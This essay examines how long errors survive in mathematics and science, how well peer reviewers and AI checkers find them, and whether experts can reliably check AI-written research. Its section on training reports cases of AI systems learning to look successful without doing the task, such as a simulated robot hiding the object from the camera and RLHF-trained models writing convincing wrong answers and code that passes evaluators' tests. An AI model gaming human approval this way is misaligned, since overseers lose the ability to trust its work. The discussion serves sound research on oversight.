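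Inoue and Minematsu (2018) announced an attack on OCB2. Someone who obtained the encryption of one message with mostly known contents could forge another that the recipient would accept as genuine. This attack did not break the secrecy of messages, but others did that autumn. Inoue and colleagues report that the standards body ISO, which had included OCB2 in a standard in 2009, removed it in 2019.

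Rogaway had recommended a later version, OCB3, for years, and the attacks do not seem to affect it. Bernstein (2018) still called the story "terrifying". Cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and trusted it largely because of the proof.

### Dates and outcomes

| Claim | Published | Error found | Years | Was the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890, by Heawood | 11 | Yes, proved in 1976 |
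| Dehn's lemma | 1910 | 1929, by Kneser | 19 | Yes, proved in 1957 |
| Roos's theorem on lim¹ | 1961 | 2002, by Neeman | 41 | No, but true with an extra hypothesis |
| Roby's divided power algebra | 1965 | 2024, by Chambert-Loir | 59 | Yes, though a lemma seems to be false |
| Baker's theorem | 1970 | 2016, by Duval | 46 | Open in 2018 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1991 | 1998, by Simpson | 7 (22 until Voevodsky agreed) | No |
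| Security of OCB2 | 2004 | 2018, by Inoue and Minematsu | 14 | No |

Voevodsky himself dates the paper with Kapranov to 1989, perhaps because a shorter version came out before the full one.

If a proof is wrong but the theorem is true, the error affects only papers that reused the proof. If the theorem is false, every paper that relied on it has to be checked. Some will still be correct, as happened with Roos's theorem, because they needed only cases in which the theorem holds.

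In the table, proofs of false theorems lasted less time on average than bad proofs of true ones, but with three cases on each side that means very little. The proofs of false theorems lasted 41, 7 and 14 years, and the others 11, 19 and 59. One might expect such a difference, because a counterexample can expose a false theorem without anyone reading the proof, as Neeman's did, while only someone who examines the argument can expose a bad proof of a true theorem.

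### Why nobody noticed

Voevodsky's lecture is unusually good evidence on this question because he describes his own mistakes. The one that frightened him most was in another paper, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers". He wrote it in 1992–93, and it became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry. He discovered that a key lemma was false only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He then proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the correction in 2006.

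Several groups had worked through the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own research, but none had noticed the error. Voevodsky concluded from this that an argument by a trusted author is hardly ever checked in detail if it is "hard to check and looks similar to arguments known to be correct".

Trust in the author played a part in Voevodsky's case. He thought that his and Kapranov's reputations were one reason nobody pressed them about Simpson's counterexample. Brent describes an earlier example. In 1888 Edvard Phragmén was preparing Henri Poincaré's prize-winning essay on the motion of three bodies for the journal *Acta Mathematica*, and he asked about passages he couldn't follow. "If the author were not what he is", he wrote, he would not hesitate to say that Poincaré had made a great mistake. A year later Poincaré admitted that he had. The essay was already in print by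 then, and the editor had to recall the copies. Trust explains Kempe's case less well, since he was a barrister who did mathematics in his spare time.

More of the cases fit the explanation that the false proof resembled a correct argument. Each of Kempe's two swaps is valid on its own and looks just like the single swap that works for four neighbours. Roos's theorem is true for groups. The component inside OCB2 is secure when used properly. In all three cases, the author applied something correct slightly outside the conditions that made it correct. A reader who recognises the familiar part is likely to approve the whole step, and the referees Greiffenhagen interviewed described reading in much this way.

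A lack of careful readers is a plausible cause too, but it is harder to establish, because nobody knows how many people read any of these proofs closely. Brent gives a clear example from a more obscure paper. In 2016 a refereed journal published a theorem by Mladen Vassilev-Missana that amounts to the equation

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

where ζ(s) is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n, and P(s) is the same sum over primes only. At s = 2, the left side is about 1.2159 and the right side about 1.2230. Anyone with a computer could have disproved the theorem in a minute. Brent did so in 2021, and only because another mathematician had sent him a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that relied on it.

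The seminars on Voevodsky's paper show that having readers isn't enough to expose an error. Whether somebody needs the exact step seems to matter more. People who use a theorem need only its statement, and people who study a proof to learn the method can follow the general idea and move on. Deligne, Chambert-Loir and Brent each had a reason to check the step that others had skipped. Deligne was checking every line, Chambert-Loir was working with a program that requires a proof of every step, and Brent had to decide whether a sensational claim was true.

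These explanations rely on hindsight. Many correct papers are also technical, written by trusted authors, similar to earlier work and seldom read in detail. The features Voevodsky lists therefore explain how an error can survive, but they are of little help in predicting which papers contain one. Finding out how much each feature matters would require comparing errors that lasted with errors that readers caught quickly, and nobody seems to have collected the errors caught quickly.

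### What a list of old errors leaves out

These cases were chosen because the errors lasted, so they show how long errors can last but not how often proofs are wrong or what share of errors readers catch. Suppose readers in one field find 90 of every 100 errors within a year and miss the other 10 for decades, while readers in another field miss all 100 for decades. A collection of long-lived errors from the first field would look the same as one from the second.

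Bernstein criticises Wikipedia's list of incomplete proofs because it consists mainly of old examples and may suggest that mathematicians no longer make such mistakes. His own list, which he says isn't comprehensive either, includes many recent errors. In 2022 Mario Berta and colleagues pointed out an error in a 2010 proof in quantum information theory and said it put "a number of established results" into question. In 2024 two teams independently found an error in a 2007 security proof for XCB, an encryption method used for disks.

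Those two errors lasted 12 and 17 years, much less than Roby's 59, but this doesn't mean that mathematicians now find errors faster. An error published in 2010 can have lasted at most 16 years by 2026. The recent errors that will last longest are missing from every list because no one has found them yet.

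## What makes checkers catch more errors?

The best-supported remedies are giving checkers the raw data behind a paper and adding a statistician to the panel. Reminding ordinary reviewers to be thorough has achieved little, and recruiting more of them helps less than you'd expect from a simple calculation. AI systems raise many valid points that human reviewers don't, but the tests so far don't allow a direct comparison of detection rates.

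### How much does another reviewer add?

In the *BMJ* training trial, the average reviewer had a 0.287 chance of finding any given major error in the first paper. If all errors are equally easy to find and reviewers work independently, three reviewers together will find 1 − 0.713³, or 64%, of the errors.

Some errors are easier to find than others, though. Suppose a reviewer has a 0.5 chance of finding each error in one half of the list and a 0.074 chance in the other half. The average chance is still 0.287, so a single reviewer finds as many errors as before. But three reviewers together now find only 54% of the errors, because they keep finding the same easy ones.

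| Reviewers | All errors equally easy | Easy half | Hard half | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 75% | 14% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 88% | 21% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 97% | 32% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 99.9% | 54% | 77% |

The even split between easy and hard errors is hypothetical, but some errors are certainly harder to catch than others, and plausible errors are among the hard ones. With these figures, an editor needs five reviewers rather than three to catch 64% of the errors. Reviewers accepted 22% of invitations in 2024, so at that rate an editor would have to send about 23 invitations to get five reviewers.

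The editor also has to act on what the reviewers report. When a panel of three catches one of the hard errors, there is a 92% chance that only one of the three has noticed it. An editor who goes by the majority may well side with the two reports that don't mention the error.

Real reviews overlap very little. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, split the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into single criticisms, then paired each one with every criticism from the same paper's other reviewers. Only about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers made the same point.

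That figure can understate how much reviewers agree, because it is a share of all possible pairs of criticisms. If two reviewers make eight criticisms each and share two, the matches are 3.1% of the 64 possible pairs but a quarter of each reviewer's list. When Kim and colleagues measured overlap as a share of each reviewer's list, they found that another human reviewer had also raised 25.8% of a given reviewer's criticisms.

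The 26% overlap doesn't measure how many new errors a second reviewer would find, because many criticisms are suggestions, such as a request to compare the method with another one. A paper can attract almost any number of suggestions, so two reviewers may ask for quite different improvements and still miss the same mistake. If all the criticisms were errors, 26% would suggest that a second reviewer adds more than in the example with easy and hard errors, where the second reviewer would repeat 45% of what the first one found.

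In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the figure would have been 75%, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but not much more. This is weak evidence about errors because the committees judged novelty and importance as well as correctness, but it does show that a committee's verdict can depend heavily on who its members are.

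### Can editors pick better reviewers?

If some reviewers are much better than others, an editor could try to choose the better ones instead of adding more reviewers. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) tested whether a reviewer's background predicts the quality of their work. It surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal where Baxt's team had planted errors in the 1990s. The journal's editors had scored 2,856 of their reviews from 1 to 5.

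Reviewers who worked at a university hospital or were less than ten years out of training tended to write slightly better reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and experience of leading a funded project didn't predict better reviews. Together, the survey answers predicted review quality with a score of 0.52 or 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The journal had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, so only 7% of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. Reviewers' backgrounds might predict quality better in an unfiltered group. In one of the older studies that Callaham and Tercier summarise, reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor and did not know who the authors were had an 87% chance of writing a good review, against 7% for those with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of reviewers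 met all four conditions, so the finding is of little use to an editor choosing a reviewer. Another study, at the *BMJ*, found that youth and statistical training together explained 2% of the variation in quality, and that the time reviewers said they had spent explained none of it.

All of these studies rely on editors' grades, and the editors didn't know which errors the manuscripts contained. Experience may help more with catching errors than with earning high grades from editors. In Cole's test on the STAR-heart paper, people who had published research and took their time found more discrepancies than other readers, but only 11.5% of the total.

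Callaham and Tercier concluded that journals should grade every review and choose reviewers by their record. That is sensible, but it selects reviewers for whatever the grades measure, which may not be how well they catch errors.

Training has a similarly weak record. Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials of workshops, mentoring and feedback from editors and found no clear effect on the quality of reviews. They used only the last of the three papers from the *BMJ* trial, by which time the trained reviewers' early lead had shrunk, so their result doesn't rule out a short-lived benefit. Telling reviewers that others would learn their names improved reviews very slightly but made the reviewers less willing to recommend rejection.

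### Adding a statistician

There is stronger evidence for specialist statistical review. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. Some also went to a statistical reviewer, some came with a suggestion that the clinical reviewers use a reporting checklist, and some had both.

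Two raters who didn't know which kind of review each manuscript had received scored the first and last versions of 115 papers on 36 items. The total could range from 36 to 180 and started at about 85. Papers gained between 4 and 5 points with clinical reviewers alone. The statistician added another 5.5 points, roughly doubling the benefit of review. The suggested checklist added 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

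The papers reviewed by a statistician had three reviewers instead of two, so part of the gain might have come from adding any third reviewer. But the largest improvements were in statistical methods, study design, clarity of reporting and the handling of multiple measurements, mostly areas where you would expect a statistician to help.

The scale is a bigger limitation because it rates how well a paper reports the research, so a clear account of a badly designed study can score well. Better reporting makes some errors visible, as with randomisation, but the trial didn't measure how many errors the statisticians caught.

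Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one by the same team and estimated the benefit at 0.58 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.98. That is the largest effect of any intervention in their review, though both trials took place at the same journal.

### Why checklists do so little

The 2007 trial only suggested a checklist, and nobody recorded whether the reviewers used it. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) describes a later trial at the same journal, in which a senior statistician checked each paper in one group against the relevant guideline and wrote an extra report. This took about 70 minutes per paper and produced 13 or 14 suggestions.

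Overall quality improved in 43% of the papers with the extra report and 20% of the others. The evidence was weaker for the main outcome, the average gain in quality, which was 0.25 on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.54. Authors also followed the checklist suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers. Many of the checklist suggestions concerned decisions that authors could no longer change when revising, such as how many patients to recruit.

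Larger trials tested a much simpler version, an email reminding reviewers to check the ten most important items that authors tend to report badly. It didn't improve the published articles. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers to Comment on Reporting Items*, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues examined the reviews of 533 manuscripts to find out where the reminder had failed.

Reviewers who received the intervention asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% for those who did not. But some of the extra requests concerned papers that the journals then rejected, and among published papers the difference in requests was only 4.2 percentage points. Authors dealt properly with just over half of the requests, which left a difference of 2.6 points in the published versions. A journal that wants to publish fewer errors therefore has to check revised papers as well as ask for better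 reviews.

People may do better with a checklist when using it is their only task. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test in which trained junior researchers checked 120 reports of randomised trials using an online tool based on the CONSORT guideline. They spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They looked only for missing information, whereas an ordinary reviewer has to use the checklist alongside several other tasks.

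### What the raw data reveal

Statisticians and reviewers using checklists still work from the manuscript, which gives little sign of false data. In February 2017 one of the editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, the anaesthetist John Carlisle, began examining every randomised trial the journal received and, for some of them, the spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports the results for 526 trials. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data would have led to retraction.

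| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

These groups are not comparable. At first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something made him suspicious, such as the authors' history or improbable figures. From early 2019 the journal asked for them routinely, but only from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, Egypt and India. Trials with patient data may therefore have been worse to begin with.

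Comparing all submissions before and after the policy change avoids much of this problem. Of the trials submitted before March 2019, Carlisle had patient data for 5% and found false data in 4%. Of those submitted afterwards, he had patient data for 65% and found false data in 29%. Dishonesty among authors is unlikely to have increased sevenfold in the same month. The suspicion behind the early requests also seems to have made only a modest difference, because he found false data in 8 of the first 16 spreadsheets (50%) and in 59 of the next 137 (43%).

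The comparison by date has its own weakness, since Carlisle may have looked harder once checking spreadsheets became routine. He also made the judgements himself, knowing which countries and authors the trials came from, and he calls this dependence on his own opinion the paper's most important problem. He used "false" for anything from copied rows of patients to incorrect calculations, so the 44% includes honest mistakes.

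Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 trials from the later period. The journal had spreadsheets of patient data for all 35 that deserved retraction. Little else distinguished these trials from the rest. They tended to have fewer authors and each was run at a single centre, but the same was true of many sound trials. The paper used the results of the journal's original investigations, so it isn't independent confirmation. Nobody knows how many of the trials without spreadsheets were also bad.

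Even with the data, Carlisle sometimes missed signs of fabrication. He edited one paper through several revisions before noticing that its spreadsheet contained repeated sequences of numbers. The authors said a medical student had made them up. In another trial, which the journal had already published, he saw the copied blocks only when he sorted 536 rows by age, height and weight. Catching false data also didn't always prevent publication. At least 24 of the trials with false data were later published, 21 of them in other journals.

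Smith remembered the *BMJ*'s few attempts to obtain data as difficult and slow. More recently, authors have been surprisingly willing to share it. Between June 2023 and February 2024, *Anaesthesia* asked for the patient data behind 68 trials, and 87% of authors sent it (Bramley 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). For six trials (9%), authors responded to the request by reporting errors in their own manuscripts, before anyone at the journal had pointed to a problem. Other journals could get the same benefit by sending an email, though perhaps only while authors believe that someone will check the data.

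### AI checkers

AI systems have improved quickly at this work. As recently as 2025, the best of ten models tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues) found 21.1% of the errors in SPOT, a set of 91 that authors had acknowledged in 83 papers. Only 6.1% of that model's reports matched a known error.

In Litvak's more recent test with 100 planted errors, combining different models caught many more errors than using any one model, while running the same model three times caught no extra errors. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93.

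Combining models helped much less than it would have if they had missed errors independently. Litvak lists nine configurations of general-purpose models with individual scores between 36 and 71. Nine independent checkers with those scores would together miss about one error in 2,000, but these nine together missed nine in 100. As in the calculation for human reviewers, some errors are hard for every checker.

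The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting text. From one paper he removed the preregistration details and the statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Whether a missing statement is an error is debatable, but it may be the only visible sign that the authors tried several analyses and kept the best. Human reviewers are also weak at catching omissions. In the BMC trial reports, authors supplied only about a fifth of the missing details during review.

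Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 caught its 71 errors with 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments probably identified real faults in the original papers, but nobody has checked how many. The AI run cost 30 cents per paper, but if an editor took five minutes to assess each comment, one paper would take more than four hours, about as long as a reviewer typically spends on a first review.

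Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring false alarms by both humans and AI. In their study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of the same 82 papers, some from the journals' own reviewers and some from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important, and supported by the evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

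| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Between 8% and 21% of the human criticisms were wrong or unclear, a rate that was not measured in the planted-error experiments. The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is too large to be explained by chance.

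The models could list at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues think this limit put the models at a disadvantage, but it may equally have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five points will leave out typos. The raters agreed on a criticism's importance only 60% of the time.

Many of the models' mistakes were claims that a paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, though the paper devoted an equation and several lines to this. But the models also read the authors' code, which one of the scientists admitted to not doing regularly because it takes so long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct.

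AI reviewers also repeat one another more than humans do. Two AI models made the same point in 21% of the pairs, compared with about 3% for two humans. The shorter AI lists exaggerate this gap, because halving the length of both lists doubles the percentage even if the reviewers agree as much as before. But list length accounts for a factor of only about two, and the observed gap is a factor of six or more. An editor with three human reviews would therefore probably gain more from the first AI review than from a second or third AI review.

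Litvak's 71% and the 29% from the *BMJ* trial come from different errors in different fields, and no human reviewed Litvak's altered papers, so the figures don't show that AI is more than twice as good at catching errors. Litvak also replaced his first set of errors because the models found them too easily, so the 71% partly reflects how hard he made the second set. He used an AI model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the results. The *BMJ*'s reviewers had little reason to write fifty comments when three were enough to reject the paper. Kim and colleagues gave humans and AI the same papers, but nobody knows how many errors those papers contain, so their study has no detection rate for either.

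### Making the author fill every gap

Omissions were the hardest errors for the AI systems to catch, and people also easily overlook a missing step in a proof. A proof assistant rejects a proof that leaves out a necessary step, which is how Fukui found the gap in the magic-square proof.

The obstacle to formalising proofs used to be the labour it took, as with the Kepler conjecture. Axiom's 24-day formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups suggests that AI agents can now do much of that work.

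Formal checking produces a different kind of false alarm, since Lean rejects steps that any specialist would accept. A rejected step may need only a few more lines of proof. Lean's acceptance is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a referee's approval, though a human still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one.

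## Does the human record predict how well experts would check AI work?

The human record gives a reasonable first estimate of how well experts would check AI-written papers that resemble ordinary ones. It probably overestimates how well they would catch errors from a system trained to win human approval, and it hardly matters for proofs that a computer has checked. Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin because it consists mostly of errors that somebody eventually caught.

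### The argument and its critics

The case for distrusting expert approval of AI work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts miss many errors in ordinary human work.
2. A system trained to win human approval may make errors that look right to humans.
3. AI systems can produce work faster than experts can check it.
4. Expert approval is therefore weak evidence that AI work is correct.

Writers on AI safety have made parts of this case for a decade. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called one part "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system on tasks that people lack the resources to evaluate often. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) worried more about relying on people's approval, because persuading someone is easier to measure, and so easier to train a system to do, than helping them find out what is true.

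Jan Leike, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, was more hopeful. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, so people could let AI systems do safety research and check the results with AI help. The researcher John Wentworth rejected the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022).

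Peer review gives each of them some support. A reviewer spends about four hours on work that may have taken months. But in the medical experiments, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the serious planted errors. Leike's plan needs checking that is reliable as well as quick, and a few hours of unaided reading isn't reliable enough.

### How training could make errors harder to see

Human authors remove the mistakes they spot, so the ones left in a submission are harder to notice than average. But authors don't choose mistakes for being hard to notice, so this filtering is most of the selection that occurs.

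Many AI systems learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters give a wrong answer a high score because it looks right, training makes similar answers more common, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Even one round of selection can make the remaining errors much harder to catch. In the earlier example, a reviewer had a 0.5 chance of finding each easy error and a 0.074 chance of finding each hard one. Suppose a company has 100 papers with one fatal error each, half of them easy and half hard, and discards every paper in which a panel of three finds the error. About 6 papers with easy errors and 40 with hard ones remain. An equally skilled new reviewer would have had a 0.287 chance of catching the error in one of the original 100 papers, but has only a 0.13 chance with one of the remaining papers,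 because most of the easy errors are gone. Authors who send a rejected paper to one journal after another without fixing it produce a similar effect on a small scale, while AI training can repeat the selection thousands of times.

There is some experimental evidence that AI systems can learn to appear successful to human judges without doing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its performance from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

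Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more relevant test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on human approval and asked people to judge the answers. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote for them.

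Those evaluators had between three and ten minutes per answer, much less than a reviewer spends on a paper, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026. Companies also now train models on problems where a program checks the result, such as a numerical answer or a formal proof. This training doesn't reward a wrong answer that looks right, although a model can still reach a correct number by a bad argument. The size of the effect on research papers is therefore unknown, but if training on approval changes how visible errors are, it should make them harder to see.

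### How many wrong papers would experts accept?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers receive 1,000 papers, of which 200 contain a fatal error. Three reviewers read each paper independently, and the editor rejects it if any of them finds the error. The editor accepts all the correct papers.

If each reviewer has a 0.287 chance of finding the error, as in the first round of the *BMJ* training trial, all three miss it in 0.713³, or 36%, of the wrong papers. The editor then accepts 72 wrong papers along with the 800 correct ones, so about 8% of the accepted papers are wrong. If the AI's training has made the errors harder to see and each reviewer's chance is only 0.1, the editor accepts 146 wrong papers, or about 15%. The last column repeats the calculation for a batch in which half the papers are wrong.

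| Chance that each reviewer finds the error | Accepted papers that are wrong, if 200 of 1,000 submissions are | The same, if 500 of 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20% | 50% |
| 0.287 | 8% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 42% |

In every row, approval is some evidence that a paper is correct. Approval by ordinary reviewers raises the odds from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, while approval by the weaker ones raises them only to between 5 and 6 to 1. The quality of the submissions matters at least as much as the quality of the reviewers. A larger share of accepted papers are wrong when ordinary reviewers receive a bad batch than when weak reviewers receive a good one.

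Because this example treats one caught error as enough, reviewers look better in it than in the raw detection rates. That rule is realistic, since most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial recommended rejection without finding most of the major errors. But a convincing AI paper may contain only one major error.

An editor can also add reviewers. Ten independent reviewers, each with a 10% chance of catching an error, would bring the share of wrong papers back to 8%. But if some errors are hard for everyone, ten reviewers won't be enough. The rule also leads the editor to reject correct papers when reviewers raise false alarms. If each of three reviewers had a 10% chance of wrongly raising a fatal objection to a correct paper, the editor would reject 217 of the 800 correct papers.

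### Clues that no longer work

Reviewers partly decide what to check by looking for signs of trouble. The referees in Greiffenhagen's study slowed down when the writing suddenly became careless, and they checked well-known authors less closely. Fluent prose, correct notation and tidy tables used to take effort and training, so they were some evidence, though weak, that the author was competent. A language model can produce them as easily for a wrong argument as for a right one.

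In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments on a large release of AI mathematics, Henry Wilton writes that a quick look suggests the papers "vary wildly in quality" as pieces of writing. If correct proofs can be badly written and wrong ones well written, a referee can learn little from the writing about where to look for errors.

Knowing that AI wrote a paper could make up for some of this. In Emerson's and Mahoney's experiments, reviewers found more errors when they disliked or distrusted a result, and many referees would distrust a paper written by AI. This helps only if referees know that AI wrote the paper and still have the energy to be suspicious after reviewing many others.

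In a small trial in 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI tested whether an AI-written paper could pass peer review. Their system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), chose its own experiments, ran them and wrote them up. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the AI conference ICLR. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed.

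The team then read their system's work and found mistakes. For example, the system credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook author instead of the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. An expert in the field could have spotted this at once, but it is a small mistake. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and staff had picked the three papers from a larger number. The trial shows that an AI-written paper could look good enough for a workshop in 2025, but not how often reviewers miss fatal errors, because nobody had established that the accepted paper contained one.

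Invented references are a more common failure, and reviewers at the main conferences have let them through. GPTZero found invented citations in 51 NeurIPS papers, each of which had been read by at least three reviewers. This means that in at least 153 reviews, the reviewer either overlooked the citations or failed to get them removed. GPTZero checked only accepted papers, so its count doesn't show how many submissions with invented references the reviewers stopped.

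Looking up one reference takes a minute, so checking a paper with 50 references would take nearly one of a reviewer's four hours. Few reviewers will spend that long on a task that has so little to do with their expertise, and they shouldn't have to, because software can do the searching.

### What paid experts found in First Proof

Judging expert checking only by unpaid reviewers with a few spare hours would be unfair. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems and has experts judge the answers.

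In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for problems like these, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Based on feedback from experts, it believed at least five of the ten attempts were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid publishing a bad proof under its own name, but it had been confident about another attempt that was judged wrong after publication. Several more were still under review.

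For the second round, the organisers paid the graders and brought them together at Harvard for two days, as Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports. The graders had up to 40 answers to judge, as many as ten from each of four entrants. Reviewing an ordinary proof takes half a year or more. They passed an answer if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is roughly what a journal means by "accept with minor revisions".

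The best system got six or seven of the ten problems right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. The scores are ranges because some answers were borderline between a minor flaw and a serious one. Mathematicians also disagreed about the elementary calculus proof in Inglis's study, so paying the graders doesn't remove this difficulty.

These scores suggest that the column for a bad batch in the table above is the more relevant one, at least for hard problems and the public models of that round. About half of ChatGPT's answers failed. If three ordinary reviewers had received a large batch of such answers, about a quarter of those they accepted would have been wrong. Newer models do better, but people will also give them harder problems.

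First Proof doesn't measure how many errors the graders missed, because no one else judged the answers. The organisers could find out by mixing in proofs with known errors, as the medical journals did. Harvard's Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI's solution "kind of a painful, thankless task", so it may be hard to find people who will do it regularly, even for pay.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

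On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. It withdrew three less than 24 hours later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation among the changes. OpenAI announced the withdrawals itself and published an explanation of the flaw alongside each withdrawn paper.

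A day is very fast compared with the 11 years that Kempe's proof survived. Important claims attract far more readers than ordinary submissions, and much of the mathematical world paid attention to this release. That attention is the best reason to think that experts would check AI's most important results better than the human record predicts. A sign error is a slip that any human author might make, so this case is no evidence that AI errors are unusually persuasive.

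The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the manuscripts, give only a minimum error rate, because after one day nobody could have read more than a small part of the release. Mathematicians gave eight to ten hours as the average time for refereeing a paper. At that rate, one referee would need three to four years of full-time work to read all 722. Three hundred referees could do it in about 24 hours each, but each paper needs people who know its subject, and some are very long, including one of 199 pages. Wilton counts more than a dozen results on the list that he cares about and expects checking and digesting them all to take months.

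Experts also have to be willing to check AI work. 金融界 reports that a group of professional mathematicians responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and that the Fields medallist Terence Tao shared the group's statement. The group said that mathematicians had not asked for this work.

How OpenAI chose the manuscripts matters too. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company's model tried about 4,000 problems. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,600 attempts produced a wrong proof and that OpenAI's own checks let 1% of those through. The release would then include 36 wrong proofs, about one for every ten problems it covers. The real number may be much lower, since many attempts probably produced no proof. But even a filter that catches 99% of wrong proofs can let many through when most of what it checks is wrong.

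One error can also invalidate several papers. Leech and colleagues point out that the model's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about which equations can be solved, relies on two other new results from the same release. A referee who checked only that paper could approve every step and still approve a false theorem, as happened with two of the papers that Bergman reviewed.

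Individuals, like companies, can use AI to produce more than they can check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, two engineers gave groups of AI agents a short description of a field and told them to make progress. Within weeks the engineers had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, and they estimated that reading everything properly would take months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

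Their most important point is that journals assume the author has already checked the work and will answer for it, which makes the reviewer a second reader. If the person who submits an AI's paper hasn't read it closely, the reviewer is the first close reader. The detection rates in the medical experiments all come from manuscripts that had a competent author before the experimenters added the errors, so those experiments never tested reviewers on work that nobody had checked.

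### Proofs that no expert has to check

Much of this matters less for mathematics that a proof assistant has verified. The proof assistant rejects a false step however convincing it looks, so training a system to write more persuasively doesn't help it get a false proof accepted. Leech and colleagues put the share of OpenAI's October results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The shortage of referees is no reason to doubt the proofs of those results.

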